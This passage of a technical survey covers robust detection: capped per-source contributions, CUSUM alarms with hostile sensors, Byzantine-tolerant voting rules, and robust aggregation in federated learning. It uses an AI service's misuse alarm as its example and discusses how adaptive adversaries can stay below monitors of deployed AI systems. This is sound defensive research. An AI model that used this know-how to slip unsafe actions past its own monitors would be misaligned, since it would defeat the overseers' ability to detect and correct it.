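If $k$ sources change their reports, they can do so one at a time, and the factors multiply. The group can therefore change the probability by a factor of at most $\exp(k\varepsilon)$, a property that *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (2023) uses to show that private methods also tolerate corrupted data. If the alarm normally fires with probability $f$, a group needs at least

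$$k \ge \frac{\ln(0.5/f)}{\varepsilon}$$

members to give it a 50% chance of firing. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, this comes to $10 \ln 5000 \approx 85.2$, so at least 86 sources.

The bound applies equally to staged alarms and deserved ones. Ten accounts can raise the probability of an alarm to at most 0.03%, and 50 accounts to at most 1.5%, even if each sends a thousand flagged requests. An operator who wants an even chance of catching a coalition of 20 accounts must accept an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.43, which lets any single account raise the false alarm rate by half. No aggregate alarm can avoid this tradeoff, because it follows directly from the limit on each source's influence. A per-source alarm can avoid it, but only by violating that limit for the sources it monitors.

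A capped total with suitable noise reaches the privacy bound. Suppose the cap is 3 and the operator adds Laplace noise, whose tails fall off exponentially, with a scale of $3/0.1 = 30$ flags. If the honest total held steady, a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would require a margin of $30 \ln 5000 \approx 256$ flags. Dividing this margin by the cap gives 85.2 again, so the formula $M/c$ for the number of sources an alarm tolerates agrees with the privacy bound.

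Canonne and colleagues also found that the best private test has nearly the same form as Huber's. It clips each source's log-likelihood ratio above and below, adds noise, and needs at most a constant factor more data than any other private test. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) points out that robust methods typically tolerate a constant fraction of bad data, but only when the honest data are well behaved. Differential privacy, by contrast, has to hold for every data set and mainly concerns a single changed record.

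### Choosing the cap

The noise gives the operator a way to choose the cap. Amin, Kulesza and colleagues (2019), in *Bounding User Contributions*, studied the case in which an analyst wants to publish the sum of many users' contributions with differential privacy. A high cap $T$ requires a lot of noise, because the noise must be able to hide the largest possible contribution. A low cap cuts off real data and biases the sum downwards. The expected error is at most

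$$\frac{T}{\varepsilon} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\ x_i - T).$$

Raising the cap by one adds $1/\varepsilon$ to the noise term and recovers one unit from every user above the cap. The best cap therefore leaves about $1/\varepsilon$ users above it, no matter how far they exceed it. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the best cap is the tenth-largest contribution.

On a normal day in the running example, the tenth-busiest account has two flags. The error is at most about 22 flags with a cap of 2, 30 with a cap of 3, and 58 with a cap of 1. The cap of 3 is slightly too high by this standard, but much closer to the best value than it is by Huber's standard.

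A common rule of thumb sets the cap at the median contribution. Amin and colleagues tested this cap and one at the 95th percentile on 20 million film ratings from 138,000 users. Each worked well at one privacy level and badly at the others. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* later proposed a method that minimises the worst error over all possible data sets. In experiments on averages, its typical error was also much lower than that of Amin and colleagues' strategy.

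More data does not always make the trade-off easier. When Amin and colleagues moved from sums to model training, they found that if a few users supply a fixed share of all the data, the analyst must either add enough noise to hide those users or cap their contributions so tightly that the data no longer represent the population. They suspected that this was unavoidable. *A Bias-Variance-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation* proves a similar result for averages, showing that no method has low bias, low variance and low privacy loss for every distribution.

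For a published sum, Amin and colleagues count everything above the cap as a loss, but an alarm operator wants to remove 497 of the broken script's 500 flags. Their rule also sets the cap from the current data, which is risky when some users are hostile. One noisy script shifts the ranking by only one place, but ten hostile accounts with nine flags each would raise the tenth-largest contribution, and therefore the cap, from 2 to 9. An operator should set the cap using data from an earlier period, ideally one that analysts have checked.

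### When the worst case is too pessimistic

Random faults do less harm than an adversary because they aren't chosen to hide a shift. Suppose 5% of sensors become three times as noisy as the rest but are still right on average. The variance of the scores rises by 40%, but a shift of 0.13 in the average of 10,000 sensors is still about 11 standard errors. An adversary controlling the same 5% could have hidden that shift completely. Random errors do harm only when they tend in one direction, as the offset of the Japanese seabed seismometer did. Flags from broken scripts always push the total up, since a count can't be negative, but if such scripts are common and appear at a steady rate, the operator can include them in the normal level of the total.

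A very small share of bad data also does not materially increase the amount of data a test needs. Vallinayagam and colleagues showed that this holds as long as the share, $e$, is small compared with the squared Hellinger distance between the hypotheses, which is the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of their probabilities. For 0.1 against 0.2 flags per account, that distance is about 0.017, or three times the share of 50 accounts in 10,000. A service looking for a doubling of flags everywhere can ignore those accounts, but one looking for a 5% rise cannot.

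Having several reports from each source helps most. The limit of 0.13 standard deviations assumes that each source reports once. If each source reports $m$ times and is either honest or hostile throughout, the operator can first average each source's reports. The averages of honest sources then lie within about $1/\sqrt{m}$ of each other, so a hostile source's average has to be equally close to avoid standing out. The smallest detectable shift falls to about $0.13/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.013 standard deviations after 100 reports. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) gives the same rate, $e/\sqrt{m}$, for learning how often each of several categories occurs.

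That gain depends on honest sources being alike. If their long-run averages differ with a standard deviation of 0.5, the detectable shift never falls below about 0.066, however long the histories are. Comparing each source with its own past removes most of these differences, but a new account has no past, and an adversary can let its accounts behave normally for months before using them.

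## Alarms over time when some sensors are faulty or hostile

Every alarm so far uses only one day's data at a time, so it ignores evidence from earlier days when misuse continues. The earlier coalition of 50 accounts raises the average total to 1,050 flags a day but trips the daily threshold only about once in five and a half years. An alarm that accumulates evidence across days can detect the same coalition in about 12 days, with no more false alarms. However, faulty and hostile sources can also add to that evidence every day.

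### A running total of evidence

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total of the evidence that something has changed and resets it to zero whenever it would fall below zero. Let $f_0$ be the distribution of observations before the change and $f_1$ the distribution after it. The evidence from observation $X_n$ is its log-likelihood ratio,

$$z_n = \ln f_1(X_n) - \ln f_0(X_n).$$

The running total $W$ starts at zero, and each observation updates it to

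$$W_n = \max(0,\ W_{n-1} + z_n).$$

The alarm fires when $W_n$ exceeds a threshold $b$.

For the imaginary AI service, let $f_0$ be a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1,000 flags a day and $f_1$ one with a mean of 1,050. A day with $x$ flags then adds $0.0488x - 50$, which is positive above about 1,025 flags. In this short run the coalition starts work on day 4:

| Day | Flags | Evidence added | Running total |
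|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | −1.70 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,040 | +0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 1,010 | −0.72 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 1,060 | +1.72 | 1.74 |
| 5 | 1,035 | +0.50 | 2.24 |
| 6 | 1,090 | +3.18 | 5.42 |
| 7 | 1,050 | +1.23 | 6.65 |

None of these days comes near 1,158 flags. On average, a normal day adds −1.21 to the total and a day with the coalition adds +1.23. With the reset, the total stays near zero until the coalition arrives and then climbs. Without it, a quiet year would leave the total at about −440, and the coalition could operate for most of another year before the total returned to zero.

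Two numbers describe the quality of such an alarm. The average run length is the average time to a false alarm when nothing changes. The detection delay is the average time from a change to the alarm, usually for the least favourable case, in which the running total is at zero when the change comes. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, survey the standard results. The average run length of CUSUM is at least $e^b$. For a large average run length $\gamma$, no method can have a delay much below

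$$\frac{\log\gamma}{I},$$

where $I$ is the average evidence per observation after the change, and CUSUM reaches this limit.

In the example, $I$ is 1.23. A threshold of 14.5 guarantees an average run length of at least 5,400 years, about the same as the daily alarm's, and the delay is roughly 14.5/1.23, or 12 days. Making false alarms ten times rarer would add only about two days to the delay. Most researchers who study faulty and hostile sensors try to keep this logarithmic relation between delay and false alarms.

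Carrying evidence over also changes what a cap achieves. If the operator caps each account at 3 flags a day and feeds the capped total into the CUSUM, the running total climbs whenever the daily average stays above about 1,025. The effective margin against a persistent source is therefore 25 flags instead of 158. Nine accounts that reach the cap every day will eventually trip the alarm, whereas it took more than 52 to trip the daily alarm. Even four would cut the average run length to about 40 years, unless the operator includes their steady noise in the normal level. The smaller margin also has a benefit, because a coalition whose members each produce 9 flags a day can hide only about 70 flags a day instead of 468, and it would still trip the alarm after about four months on average.

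### Bounding what each reading can add

Without a cap, the broken script's day of 1,500 flags adds 23 to the running total and trips the alarm at once. Zhang and colleagues limit such jumps by replacing the log-likelihood ratio itself. They monitor $K$ streams of data, such as sensors, and keep a separate running total for each stream $k$:

$$W_{k,n} = \max\left(0,\ W_{k,n-1} + \frac{f_1(X_{k,n})^{\alpha} - f_0(X_{k,n})^{\alpha}}{\alpha}\right).$$

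As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the new term approaches the log-likelihood ratio and the scheme becomes ordinary CUSUM. For larger $\alpha$, the term is bounded if the densities $f_0$ and $f_1$ are bounded. The table compares the two for normally distributed readings with a standard deviation of 1, when the alarm is designed to detect a rise in the mean from 0 to 1.

| Reading | Log-likelihood ratio | Bounded term, $\alpha = 0.51$ |
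|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.28 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 0.00 |

A reading of 10 is almost impossible under either distribution. Both densities and their difference are practically zero, so this scheme ignores the reading, whereas Huber's clipped test would count it at the clipping limit. Ignoring it works well for a glitch but badly for a real change much larger than the designer expected. A sensor whose average jumps to 5 gains only about 0.05 per reading, a third of what it would gain if its average rose to 1, and a sensor whose average jumps to 10 gains practically nothing. The scheme therefore also needs a per-source alarm for extreme readings.

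To measure robustness, Zhang and colleagues adapt the breakdown point to false alarms. Suppose the operator sets the threshold for an average run length of $\gamma$ on clean data. The false alarm breakdown point is the smallest share of outliers that, in the worst case, makes the logarithm of the actual average run length negligible compared with $\log\gamma$ as $\gamma$ grows. Below that share, the operator can still make false alarms exponentially rarer by raising the threshold.

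For ordinary CUSUM on normal data the false alarm breakdown point is zero, because one reading can add any amount. With $\alpha = 0.51$ it is 23.3%, the highest value that any $\alpha$ gives for this shift. The figure follows from the balance between normal readings and outliers. A normal reading lowers the running total by 0.155 on average (ignoring the reset), and an outlier raises it by at most 0.51. If $e$ is the share of outliers, the total starts to climb when

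$$0.51\,e > 0.155\,(1-e),$$

which happens at $e \approx 23.3\%$. Larger shifts allow more outliers. For the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, the best choice is $\alpha = 0$, because its log-likelihood ratio already has an upper and a lower limit. Ordinary CUSUM then has a breakdown point of about 27% for a shift of 1.

Outliers can also hide a real change, and waiting longer does not always help. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, study a single stream in which up to a share $e$ of the readings may be corrupted to take any value. If the uncorrupted readings have light tails, no alarm can reliably detect a shift smaller than roughly $e$ times a logarithmic factor, measured in units of their spread. If the uncorrupted readings are known only to have finite variance, the limit is on the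 order of $\sqrt{e}$, or about a tenth of the spread when 1% of readings are corrupted. Averaging each source's history lowered the corresponding limit for a population of sources, but that works only if the operator knows which readings come from the same source.

Even an enormous shift takes a few readings to confirm. If 1% of readings are bad, the chance that $k$ in a row are bad is $0.01^k$. Suppose the change comes after 10,000 readings and the operator accepts a 1% chance of any false alarm before then. The chance of a false alarm at each reading can then be only about one in a million, so the alarm must wait for three extreme readings. Tang and colleagues prove that the delay for very large shifts grows in this way.

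### Combining many running totals

An alarm for the whole system has to combine the $K$ running totals, and Zhang and colleagues study two main ways of doing so. A soft-threshold sum subtracts a floor $d$ from each total and adds up whatever remains above zero:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\ W_{k,n} - d) \ge b.$$

A top-$r$ sum adds only the $r$ largest totals. With $r = 1$ it becomes the MAX rule, which fires when any single total is high enough, and with $r = K$ it becomes the SUM rule, which adds all the totals. The floor and the choice of $r$ are both meant to leave out unaffected streams, whose totals are chance fluctuations.

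Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 streams and set each rule's threshold to give an average run length of about 5,000 steps. They raised the mean from 0 to 1 in some of the streams and measured the delay before an alarm. In another test, they replaced 10% of all readings with noise three times as spread out and computed an efficiency score, where higher is better: the logarithm of the average run length divided by the delay.

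| Rule | Breakdown point | Delay, 1 stream affected | Delay, 10 affected | Delay, 100 affected | Efficiency with outliers, 10 affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, soft threshold | 23.3% | 41.0 | 9.2 | 3.9 | 0.68 |
| Bounded, top 10 | 23.3% | 40.6 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 0.68 |
| Bounded, MAX | 23.3% | 27.7 | 15.6 | 11.9 | 0.46 |
| Bounded, SUM | 23.3% | 63.7 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary CUSUM, soft threshold | 0 | 33.6 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 0.43 |

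With ten streams affected, the bounded term adds 1.7 steps on clean data and raises the efficiency from 0.43 to 0.68 when there are outliers. But with one stream affected, ordinary CUSUM scores 0.27 on the contaminated data and the bounded version only 0.17. MAX is quickest when one stream changes and SUM when all of them do, as their designs suggest. Li (2017), in *Efficient Global Monitoring Statistics for High-Dimensional Data*, argues that no single floor suits every case, and instead compares the ranked list of running totals with the list expected by chance.

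The 23.3% figure assumes that outliers fall at random across all the streams. If one sensor out of 100 is hostile, only 1% of the readings are bad, but they all go into the same running total and can each raise it by 0.51. The soft-threshold rule in the table, with $b = 8.5$ and $d = 0.89$, would fire after at most 19 such readings. A bound on each reading slows a hostile source down but doesn't limit its eventual influence. Limiting that influence would require a cap on the source's running total, or a rule that never acts on one source alone.

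### One hostile sensor

Researchers who study hostile sensors mostly take the second route. Bayraktar and Lai (2013), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, started with an alarm that pools the readings of $N$ sensors in one ordinary CUSUM. If a single hostile sensor always reports strong evidence of a change, the running total climbs steadily from the start, and the time to a false alarm is as short as an ordinary detection delay. Raising the threshold lengthens both in proportion, so the delay grows linearly with the average run length to a false alarm instead of logarithmically.

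Their formulas show how severe this is for nine sensors with standard random noise and a signal that drifts upwards at a rate of 1 after the change. If all nine are honest, a threshold of 10 gives an average run length of about 4,890 time units and a delay of 2. The hostile sensor cuts the average run length to 2, the same as the delay. Raising the threshold enough to restore the average run length to 4,890 would increase the delay to at least 1,760.

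Bayraktar and Lai propose two remedies. In the second-alarm scheme, each sensor runs its own CUSUM, and the control centre ignores the first local alarm and acts on the second. A hostile sensor can supply only one of the two alarms. In the group-wise scheme, the control centre splits the sensors into three groups, runs one pooled CUSUM for each group, and acts when two groups have raised an alarm. Under both schemes, the detection delay again grows logarithmically with the average run length. For the nine sensors and an average run length of 4,890, the upper bounds on the delay are roughly 36 for the second-alarm scheme and 11 for the group-wise scheme. An operator who knew which sensor was hostile could ignore it and achieve a delay of about 2.

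The groups are faster because three sensors together gather evidence faster than one. Two groups would not be enough, because the hostile sensor could block the alarm indefinitely by keeping its own group silent if the control centre waited for both, and could trigger the alarm if the centre acted on either. With three groups, two are always free of the hostile sensor. Grouping requires more communication than the second-alarm scheme, since the control centre needs every reading rather than a single bit from each sensor.

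### Waiting for the L-th alarm

Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai (2016), in *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection*, extended this to $K$ sensors of which up to $M$ are hostile. They also allowed for honest sensors that the event doesn't reach. If $B$ honest sensors are affected, an alarm that waits for $L$ local alarms works only when

$$M + 1 \le L \le B \le K - M.$$

If $L$ were $M$ or less, the hostile sensors could trip the alarm by themselves. If $L$ were more than $B$, they could stay silent, and the alarm would go off only if an unaffected sensor signaled by mistake. Within the permitted range, the worst case for false alarms is that every hostile sensor signals all the time, so only $L - M$ honest sensors have to signal by mistake to trip the alarm. The worst case for detection is that every hostile sensor stays silent, so $L$ affected honest sensors must signal.

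In this example, two of the 11 sensors are hostile, and an event affects all nine honest ones. The last column gives the approximate delay of a voting rule that requires $L$ running totals to be above the threshold at the same time. This delay assumes an average run length of a million readings and a rise of one standard deviation.

| $L$ | Honest mistakes that complete a false alarm | Honest detections needed if hostile sensors stay silent | Approximate delay |
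|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | false alarms at will |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 28 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 9 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 | 10, but only 9 exist | no reliable detection |

Waiting for more votes makes the alarm faster because several honest sensors are rarely wrong at the same moment, so the operator can lower each sensor's threshold to about $\log\gamma/(L-M)$ and still keep the same average run length. The gain disappears if local alarms stay on after sounding, because mistakes by honest sensors then accumulate. Under that rule, the approximate delay is 28 for every $L$ from 3 to 9. The figures leave out the extra wait for the slowest sensors, which matters most when $L$ is large. For networks without hostile sensors, Fellouris and colleagues mention that waiting for about half of the affected sensors may work better in practice than waiting for all of them.

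A large $L$ is a gamble on how far the event spreads. If it affected only five honest sensors, the rule with $L = 6$ would fail. Fellouris and colleagues therefore propose Low-Sum-CUSUM, which leaves out the $M$ largest running totals and adds up the rest. Its delay is approximately

$$\frac{\log\gamma}{(B-M)\,I}.$$

In the example, this gives about 4 readings when all nine honest sensors are affected, 9 when five are, and 28 when three are. The operator doesn't need to know $B$ in advance. The rule is the opposite of a top-$r$ sum, which Fellouris and colleagues reject because a hostile sensor can always make its total one of the largest. Low-Sum-CUSUM did best in their simulation with one hostile and five honest sensors. With two hostile and three honest sensors, the ranking reversed, and waiting for the third local alarm did best.

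Fellouris and colleagues conjectured that no rule could improve on this delay to a first approximation, and Huang, Huang and Lin (2019) proved it in *Asymptotic Optimality in Byzantine Distributed Quickest Change Detection*. In their worst case, the hostile sensors report abnormal readings before the event and normal ones after it. A group of $M$ hostile and $M$ honest sensors then produces the same mixture of readings before and after the event, so the control centre learns nothing from it. Each hostile sensor cancels an honest one, so in this case 11 sensors with two hostile ones do no better than seven honest ones. The proof also implies that one bit per sensor is enough to reach the limit.

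### Where the assumptions fail

All these rules need an upper bound on the number of hostile sensors, set in advance, and they fail abruptly if that bound is too low. With $L = 3$, a third hostile sensor lets the adversary trigger false alarms at will. Low-Sum-CUSUM has the same weakness, since a third hostile running total would stay in the sum and could grow without limit. If $M$ is set to 4 to be safe, neither rule can guarantee detection of an event that affects fewer than five honest sensors.

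An operator might try to identify hostile sensors as the data come in. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* describes a method that counts how often each sensor's report disagrees with the overall decision, and discards sensors whose record differs from what honest ones would produce. This should work well against sensors that constantly send false reports, but it would not identify a sensor that reports honestly until the day of the attack before that attack begins.

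The rules also assume that honest sensors make mistakes independently. In the example with $L = 6$, each honest sensor may exceed the lower threshold by chance up to 3% of the time. That is tolerable only because four of them rarely exceed it together. A storm or a shared communications fault could push all four above it at once, as one fault did with three of the stations behind ShakeAlert's false warning in Nevada.

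A single total has a similar problem, and CUSUM tolerates it no better than the daily threshold does. If daily flags exceeded the variation a Poisson distribution predicts by as much as Javed and Paxson's login failures did, the CUSUM on the service's total would give a false alarm roughly every four years instead of every 5,400 years or more.

In a misuse alarm, the hardest requirement to meet is having enough affected honest sensors. A coalition's misuse doesn't change how honest accounts behave, so $B$ is zero and no choice of $L$ satisfies the condition. The rules become usable if the sources are separate detectors that all monitor the same accounts. For example, three independently built classifiers could each run a CUSUM on the whole service's traffic, and the operator could act on the second alarm. One broken or manipulated classifier could not then trigger or block the alarm on its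 own.

### Changes chosen to be small

An adversary who knows how the alarm works can choose the size of the change, which the standard delay formula treats as fixed. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) points out that the classical results fail when the adversary makes its activity look more like normal data as the operator demands fewer false alarms. Its continuous-time counterpart, *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025), derives the delay for different rates at which the adversary shrinks the change.

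The running example shows what an adversary gains from patience. If a coalition adds $\delta$ flags a day to a normal total of 1,000, the evidence per day is about $\delta^2/2000$. With the threshold at 14.5, a CUSUM designed for exactly that rise takes about $29{,}000/\delta^2$ days to fire, and by then the coalition has produced about

$$\frac{29{,}000}{\delta}$$

flags. At 50 flags a day that is 580 flags in 12 days, and at 10 flags a day it is 2,900 flags in 290 days. Halving the daily rate doubles the total that the coalition gets through before the alarm, but it takes four times as long.

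These delays hold only if the operator guessed the right $\delta$. The CUSUM designed for a rise of 50 would take more than a century on average to detect a rise of 10, because the running total still falls on most days. Running several CUSUMs side by side, each designed for a different rise, solves most of this problem and requires only a small increase in the thresholds. With five CUSUMs, raising every threshold by $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$ roughly offsets the extra chances of a false alarm.

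*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) applies a similar idea to deployed AI systems. Its monitor records whether each episode of use was safe or unsafe, and averages the evidence over many possible rates of unsafe episodes. The false alarm guarantee holds even if the episodes aren't independent, as long as the chance of an unsafe episode, given everything before it, never exceeds a reference rate $p_0$ while there is no attack. Then the expected evidence never grows, and Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the evidence ever reaches the alarm threshold.

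The adversary in this model may change its rate of attack from one episode to the next. Even so, the number of unsafe episodes above the reference rate, as long as the alarm has stayed silent, can be at most about

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} H L},$$

where $H$ is the number of episodes in the deployment and $L$ here stands for the threshold on the logarithm of the evidence. With 10,000 episodes and a threshold of 10, the adversary can cause about 220 extra unsafe episodes without tripping the alarm. In a deployment a hundred times as long it can cause ten times as many, so the hidden share shrinks from 2.2% to 0.22% while the hidden number keeps growing.

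## Clipping and robust averaging in distributed and federated learning

So far, each source has sent the alarm a single number. When many computers train one machine learning model together, each sends a long list of numbers, one for every parameter of the model. A server has to combine these lists without letting a faulty or hostile source spoil the result. Engineers usually call the sources workers when they are in one data centre. In federated learning, the sources are called clients. These are devices or institutions, such as phones or hospitals, that keep their data and send only proposed changes to the model.

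In each round of training, the server sends the current model to the workers, and each worker computes an update that would improve the model on its own data. The server then combines the updates, usually by taking a plain average, and applies the result to the model.

### One worker against an average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that under any weighted average a single Byzantine worker can choose the result. Suppose 99 honest workers send updates whose average is $g$, and the hundredth wants the overall average to be some other vector $U$. It sends $100U - 99g$, and the server computes

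$$\frac{99g + (100U - 99g)}{100} = U.$$

Different weights only change the multipliers. To remove the hostile worker's influence, the server would have to give it a weight of zero, which requires knowing which worker is hostile.

Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluders can defeat the obvious remedy of using the one update closest to all the others, as measured by the sum of squared distances. Suppose ten workers each send a single number. Eight honest workers send 0, one colluder sends 90 and the other sends 10. The first colluder's 90 raises the average of all ten to 10, which is exactly what the second colluder sent. Because the average always has the smallest sum of squared distances to the whole set, the server picks the second colluder's value.

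Their own rule, Krum, ignores the updates that are far away. (The name comes from a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire.) If at most $f$ of $n$ workers are Byzantine, the server gives each update $V_i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to $V_i$, and uses the update with the lowest score. In the example with ten workers and $f=2$, each update counts its six nearest neighbours. An honest 0 has six other zeros nearby and scores 0, while the colluder's 10 scores 600. The guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$, so 100 workers can include up to 48 Byzantine ones, provided the honest updates do not vary too much.

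### Medians, trimming and clipping

Krum keeps one update and discards the rest. The coordinate-wise median and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean combine the proposed values for each parameter separately. The geometric median treats each update as a whole vector and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) showed that several of these rules can fail even when every worker is honest. If an odd number of workers each send $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the true mean is 0, but the median is always $+1$ or $-1$, however many workers there are. In a more realistic test, 16 honest workers learned to recognise handwritten digits from data in which half the examples showed one digit, a quarter showed another, and so on. Most updates came from the two most common digits, so the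 median and the geometric median stayed close to those updates. The resulting models never exceeded 75% accuracy, which is those two digits' combined share of the data.

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed centered clipping instead. The server starts from a reference point $v$, normally the combined update of the previous round, and computes

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\,\min\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right).$$

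The server uses an update $x_i$ unchanged if it lies within a distance $\tau$ of the reference point. Otherwise, the server moves it straight toward the reference point until it is $\tau$ away. This is the same cap used for the earlier alarms, except that it limits the length of a vector, measured from the last result instead of from zero.

With 100 workers and a radius of 1, one worker moves the result by at most $1/100 = 0.01$ per step, whatever it sends. Twenty colluders who all push in the same direction move it by at most 0.2. Honest workers pull back, so repeating the step does not let the error grow forever. If the 80 honest workers all send the same vector and the result has drifted a distance $d$ from it, they pull back by $0.8d$. The drift stops when $0.8d = 0.2$, at $d = 0.25$. For a share $\delta$ of colluders the general answer is

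$$d = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,\tau,$$

as long as $\delta$ is at most one half. Beyond that the colluders always win the tug of war and the drift never stops. When the updates are single numbers, the resting point is exactly the Huber estimator from the earlier table.

### What the guarantee concedes

A bound on each worker's push does not say how good the combined update is. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore call a rule robust if

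$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} - \bar{x} \rVert^2 \le c\,\delta\,\rho^2.$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the server's result, $\bar{x}$ is the average of the honest updates, $\delta$ is the share of bad workers, and $c$ is a constant. The spread $\rho^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared distance between two honest updates. The rule must return the exact honest average when there are no bad workers or when all honest workers agree. The median fails this requirement, as the example with $+1$ and $-1$ shows.

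(*Fixing by Mixing*, a 2023 paper, can still prove a bound for a slightly adapted Krum because *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) uses a looser definition. The multiplier in its bound is 8 with 20 bad workers out of 100, and it remains 6 when there are none.)

The definition allows an error that grows with the honest spread $\rho$, and no rule can avoid this. Karimireddy and colleagues show a matching lower limit on the squared error, which in the worst case is at least $\delta\rho^2$, even with unlimited workers. With 20% bad workers, the worst-case error is therefore at least about $0.45\rho$. This limit on the error grows with the square root of the fraction of bad workers, $\delta$, as Tang and colleagues also found for a single stream whose honest readings have finite variance but possibly heavy tails.

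When updates have many parameters, colluders can move far from the true average without standing out. Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest updates vary independently in each, with a standard deviation of 1. An honest update then lies about 1,000 units from the true average, and two honest updates lie about 1,414 units apart. Colluders who all submit the true average with every parameter shifted by 0.1 are only 100 units from it and about 1,005 from each honest update. No single parameter looks odd, and the colluders look more typical than any honest worker by Krum's score, so Krum picks one of them.

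The proven constants are also too weak to reassure a practitioner, so the practical case for centered clipping rests on experiments. The theorem covers at most 10% bad workers and has $c = 4000$, which at 10% permits an error 20 times as large as $\rho$. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise these numbers.

### Momentum as memory

A small hidden push does little damage in one round, but the damage can add up over thousands of rounds if the push always points the same way. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any rule that treats workers as interchangeable in every round, as Krum and the median do, leaves an error that longer training cannot remove. Their centered clipping has the same weakness if workers send updates based only on the current round.

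Their remedy is worker momentum. Each honest worker keeps a running average of its own updates and sends that average to the server:

$$m_t = (1-\beta)\,g_t + \beta\,m_{t-1}.$$

Here $g_t$ is the worker's new update, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how long the memory lasts. Random noise changes from round to round and mostly cancels in the average, whereas a constant bias survives in full. In the long run, the averages of honest workers have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$ times that of their single updates. For a persistent bias of 0.3 standard deviations, this gives:

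| Momentum $\beta$ | Spread of honest messages | Bias divided by that spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no memory) | 1.00 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 4.2 |

A hostile worker can skip the averaging and send any message. But the honest messages now form a much tighter cluster, so the server can shrink the clipping radius in proportion. A hostile worker's bias that was once hidden among the honest messages now stands out or gets clipped.

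Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 25 workers, 5 of them hostile (11 in one attack). Momentum generally helped every rule, and centered clipping with momentum was the best in almost every test. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on federated learning, compares defences on properties that include the use of history. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) applies the idea to Muon, a newer training method that orthogonalises the momentum before each step. The server uses a geometric median to combine the workers' momentum. The tests had 5 hostile workers out of 25 for images and 2 out of 9 for language.

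The memory works like a separate running total for each sensor and has similar limits. It works only if the same workers are hostile throughout. If a different set could misbehave in each round, every method would have the permanent error, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance so that a worker cannot return under another name. A long memory also responds slowly. With $\beta = 0.99$, an honest worker's message takes about 69 rounds to reflect half of a lasting change in its data.

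### When honest clients differ

Momentum averages out noise over time, but not real differences between clients. A hospital that treats mostly elderly patients, for example, sends different updates from a children's hospital in every round. Colluding clients can therefore keep passing off malicious updates as normal differences, however long training runs. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) notes that robustness is impossible in general without some limit on how much honest clients differ.

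*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) compared eight robust rules under five kinds of attack, one of them at two strengths. Of the 20 clients, 5 were hostile. These attackers added noise, reversed their updates, mislabelled their training data or made shifts small enough to pass as normal variation among honest clients. In one set of runs, all clients had similar data. In another, their data differed so much that each client lacked some classes. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%, for clients that trained for 50 steps between rounds.

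| Rule | Similar data, no attack | Similar data, worst attack | Differing data, no attack | Differing data, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 80% | 10% | 63% | 10% |
| Krum | 72% | 55% | 27% | 10% |
| Median | 81% | 65% | 58% | 17% |
| Trimmed mean | 81% | 61% | 63% | 19% |
| Centered clipping | 80% | 10% | 63% | 10% |
| Clipped clustering | 80% | 63% | 63% | 24% |

When clients held differing data, every rule's accuracy fell to 24% or lower in its worst case, and Krum lost most of its accuracy even without an attack. Li and colleagues' own rule, clipped clustering, caps every update at the median length seen so far, sorts the updates into two groups by direction, and averages the larger group.

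Centered clipping did badly here because the noisy and exaggerated attacks defeated it, although a cap should handle these attacks most easily. The radius was probably much larger than an honest update, so it hardly restricted anyone. Karimireddy and colleagues had found the rule stable for radii from 0.1 to 1,000, but an operator cannot assume the same stability in a new setting. *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (2026) derives a radius from the parameters of the problem, for workers that exchange updates with their neighbours without a server. It proves that this radius leaves honest messages unchanged under stated conditions. According to the paper, the thresholds in an earlier clipping method depend on quantities that nobody can know in a real deployment.

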